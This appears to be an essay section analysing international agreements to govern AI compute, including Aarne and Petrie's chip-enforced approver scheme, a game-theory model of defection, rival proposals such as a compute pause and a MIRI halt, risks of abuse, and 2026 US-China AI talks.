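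Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the old version. This protects the system from one stubborn approver, but two of the three could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Two could also publicly sign the repair and secretly extend the old version for use in some of their own data centres. One possible remedy, whose details nobody has worked out, is to keep each approver's signing key inside a sealed device that numbers every signature, so that conflicting versions can't both be valid.

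Unanimity also gives the approver with the highest tolerance for risk the final say on any new restriction. If each approver independently accepts a proposed rule 90 per cent of the time, all three of three approvers agree on 73 per cent of proposals, but all ten of ten agree on only 35 per cent. Voting would be faster, but if a rule needs seven votes out of ten, a state with three votes can't block it alone. The others could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip that only that state uses, so a powerful state would probably insist on a veto.

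If negotiations failed, the baseline ruleset would let small clusters and approved programs keep running, so a dispute over frontier research would not cut off the computing that hospitals and power grids need. Large states would still object because they would lose the ability to train frontier models. A generous baseline would reassure them, but it would also leave more computing power available for misuse.

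No signature scheme can stop a state that makes its own chips from leaving out the guarantee processor. The member states would have to keep renegotiating which chips need one, as in ordinary diplomacy.

### When breaking an agreement pays

A common objection to any such agreement is that a state could gain too much by cheating. Aarne and Petrie examine this objection with a simple model of two rival blocs. Each bloc can cooperate, by joining the agreement and following it, or defect, by racing to develop AI as quickly as possible.

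Under the model's assumptions, if both blocs cooperate, the present balance of power continues and they avoid the major risks from AI. If they race, one bloc eventually dominates the other, unless a catastrophe harms both. Possible catastrophes include a great-power war, a disastrous misuse of AI and loss of control over AI systems. A bloc that joins the agreement and then defects first has a better chance of winning the race, but it gives up the agreement's protection.

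Aarne and Petrie conclude that both blocs could have reason to join an agreement and stay in it under fairly modest conditions. In their example, the blocs value winning about 1.5 times as much as the present balance, and the first to defect has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. Believing that there is about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could then be enough to deter both from defecting.

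A simplified calculation gives nearly the same result. Let the present balance be worth 1, winning 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe 0. If c is the chance of catastrophe in a race and p is the first defector's chance of winning when no catastrophe happens, cooperation is better as long as

(1 − c) × p × 1.5 < 1.

With p at 0.75 and c at 0.10, defecting is worth 1.01, so the two choices are almost equal. If c rises to 0.12, defecting is worth 0.99 and cooperating is slightly better. If fast detection keeps p below two thirds, cooperating is better even without any risk of catastrophe. This is the main reason Aarne and Petrie prefer agreements that let the other side respond quickly.

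They call the model simplistic and list its simple payoffs and its binary outcomes and choices among its limitations. They still expect the general conclusion to hold in a more realistic version. That seems optimistic, because the result depends heavily on the numbers. If a government values winning three times as much as the present balance, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 56 per cent before cooperation is better. If it values winning at 1.5 but believes it has a 95 per cent chance of winning, the threshold is 30 per cent. Leaders act on the risk they perceive, so a government that puts it at 2 per cent would defect in all of these cases except the one with fast detection. The model also leaves out small violations, such as exceeding a FLOP limit by a fifth and waiting to see whether anyone notices.

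Safety guarantees could make an agreement more or less stable. If a guarantee makes systems built under the agreement safer or more useful, states have more reason to stay. But a state that leaves can use the same guarantee to race more safely. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in a race is 15 per cent and a cheap guarantee would prevent half of it. With the example's other numbers, the value of defecting rises from 0.96 to 1.04, and the agreement no longer holds. Guarantees would stabilise an agreement more reliably if they reduced the risks of cooperating more than the risks of racing.

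A state may also fear that AI will leave it defenceless, even if nobody loses control of a system. Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise that might help. A "balance of power" guarantee would keep any state from getting too far ahead, for example through caps on training, shared access to the best models or a mutual veto over new training runs. A "sovereignty" guarantee would let the leading state continue if it promised not to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents or threaten those states with new weapons.

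The leading state would much prefer to promise other states sovereignty, since it could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. A state that is behind has good reason to insist on a balance of power while it still has leverage. If it waits until someone invents an unforeseen way to disable its missiles, it may be too weak to bargain. Checking that nobody is developing one could require monitoring a country's entire research system.

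### Rival plans for an international regime

Other proposals would build different institutions around the control of chips, and they give safety guarantees quite different roles.

| Proposal | Main restriction | Role of safety guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's four institutions | States without certified regulation can't import advanced chips | Possible evidence for approving a training run; a safety case could also be enough |
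| Global "Compute Pause Button" | Nobody trains a model above a compute threshold | None in triggering the pause |
| The MIRI team's halt | Nobody does frontier AI development | One possible source of the confidence needed to restart |
| Aarne and Petrie's agreements | Members choose, and chips report or enforce | Precise rules that a chip can check |

Belfield's proposal starts with national regulation. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor and harmonise the national systems. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would deny advanced chips to states whose regulation the agency hadn't certified. A joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs. This structure would give each country's licensing office leverage, because a state that ignored its own rules could lose its supply of chips.

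Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose the pause button, use computation as the trigger because tests of a model's capabilities can miss unknown dangers. They would use tests only to adjust the threshold. If a new model matched the performance of an older one with half the computation, an expert panel could lower the threshold. A formal guarantee can also miss unknown dangers, since it covers only the harms in its specification. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their whole system to taxation, in which a law defines what people owe, employers withhold some of it in advance and auditors look for evasion afterwards.

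Ending the MIRI team's proposed halt would require guarantees or some other source of justified confidence, so every member would have a reason to argue about the standard of evidence. A state that is behind might reject good evidence to keep the halt in place, while the leader might accept weak evidence to end it. States that agreed to a halt would be wise to decide who judges the evidence before anyone knows which country will produce it.

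These plans could coexist with guarantees for narrow systems such as the grid controller. They differ most over what to do about general-purpose models.

### The power to refuse compute

An authority that can stop dangerous AI projects can also stop legitimate ones. The states that control the supply of chips could use safety as a reason to hold back their competitors. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the risk of this would depend largely on whether the agency certified countries based on their regulation or their alliances. The joint project would concentrate power further, because the same group of countries would own the strongest models and have the most influence over who else could get chips.

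Poorer countries would have little say in most of these plans. A country that wants one modest data centre might not be able to afford the inspectors and lawyers that certification would require. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a seat as a collective approver. This would give them a veto, but they could use it only if dozens of governments with different interests agreed.

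Approved copies of leading models could make exclusion less harmful. Under Aarne and Petrie's "controlled deployment", a recipient would run the model privately on its own sealed chips, and the supplier couldn't take it back. This is much better for the recipient than a service a foreign company can switch off. But the recipient would still depend on the approvers for the chips' rules and on the supplier for newer models.

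A captured authority could be dangerous even to its own members. Governments might use the rules to censor certain models, or to force a successful developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie propose several limits on this power:

- the agreement would cover only genuine threats to international security, and states could write this limit into national law;
- enforcement would apply to specialised AI chips and not to personal phones or computers;
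- rule changes would need the consent of several states;
- owners would always know what they were disclosing and could refuse an illegal demand.

These are sensible limits, but governments can stretch them. BIS already treats the spread of disinformation as a national security reason for its chip controls, so "international security" could cover a great deal. Requiring consent from several states protects a minority only if at least one of those states is willing to defend it. The right to refuse a demand may also be useless in practice if other states treat refusal as evidence of cheating.

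Aarne and Petrie point out that governments would adopt such a system only if they believed AI was comparable to nuclear technology, in which case they would probably impose some oversight anyway. Sealed chips might then protect privacy better than open inspections, which is a good argument for using them instead of cruder surveillance. This doesn't show that the resulting authority would be safe from abuse, so courts and legislatures would still need some way to challenge it.

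### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two states that matter most to any of these agreements, have only recently started formal talks. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither mentions inspections, chip registers or limits on training.

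Even for the incident channel, the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably specialist staff. In the United States, these reporting duties currently come from state laws such as California's.

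The dialogue has continued under the officials who also manage the two countries' trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, and the two sides set the next for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Earlier that month, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), similarly argues that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common testing methods would be a useful start for certificates that both sides accept, but they would not help either side find a secret project.

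Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

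This understanding is far from an enforceable agreement. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It would also be one of the hardest promises to verify. Aarne and Petrie discuss drones with sealed chips that require human approval, but they don't know how to stop an army from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when a war begins.

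The American position on wider rules is unclear. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the APEC summit in the same city, he spoke of having to watch AI carefully, but he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it, as VOA reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can currently support. That fits Ammann's judgement in May that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

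Chip controls make a broader agreement more valuable but harder to reach. The United States tightened its rules on rented computing three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. China could reasonably suspect that a register of its chips would help Washington enforce those controls. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but it would be giving up a measurable lead for a promise that neither side yet knows how to verify.
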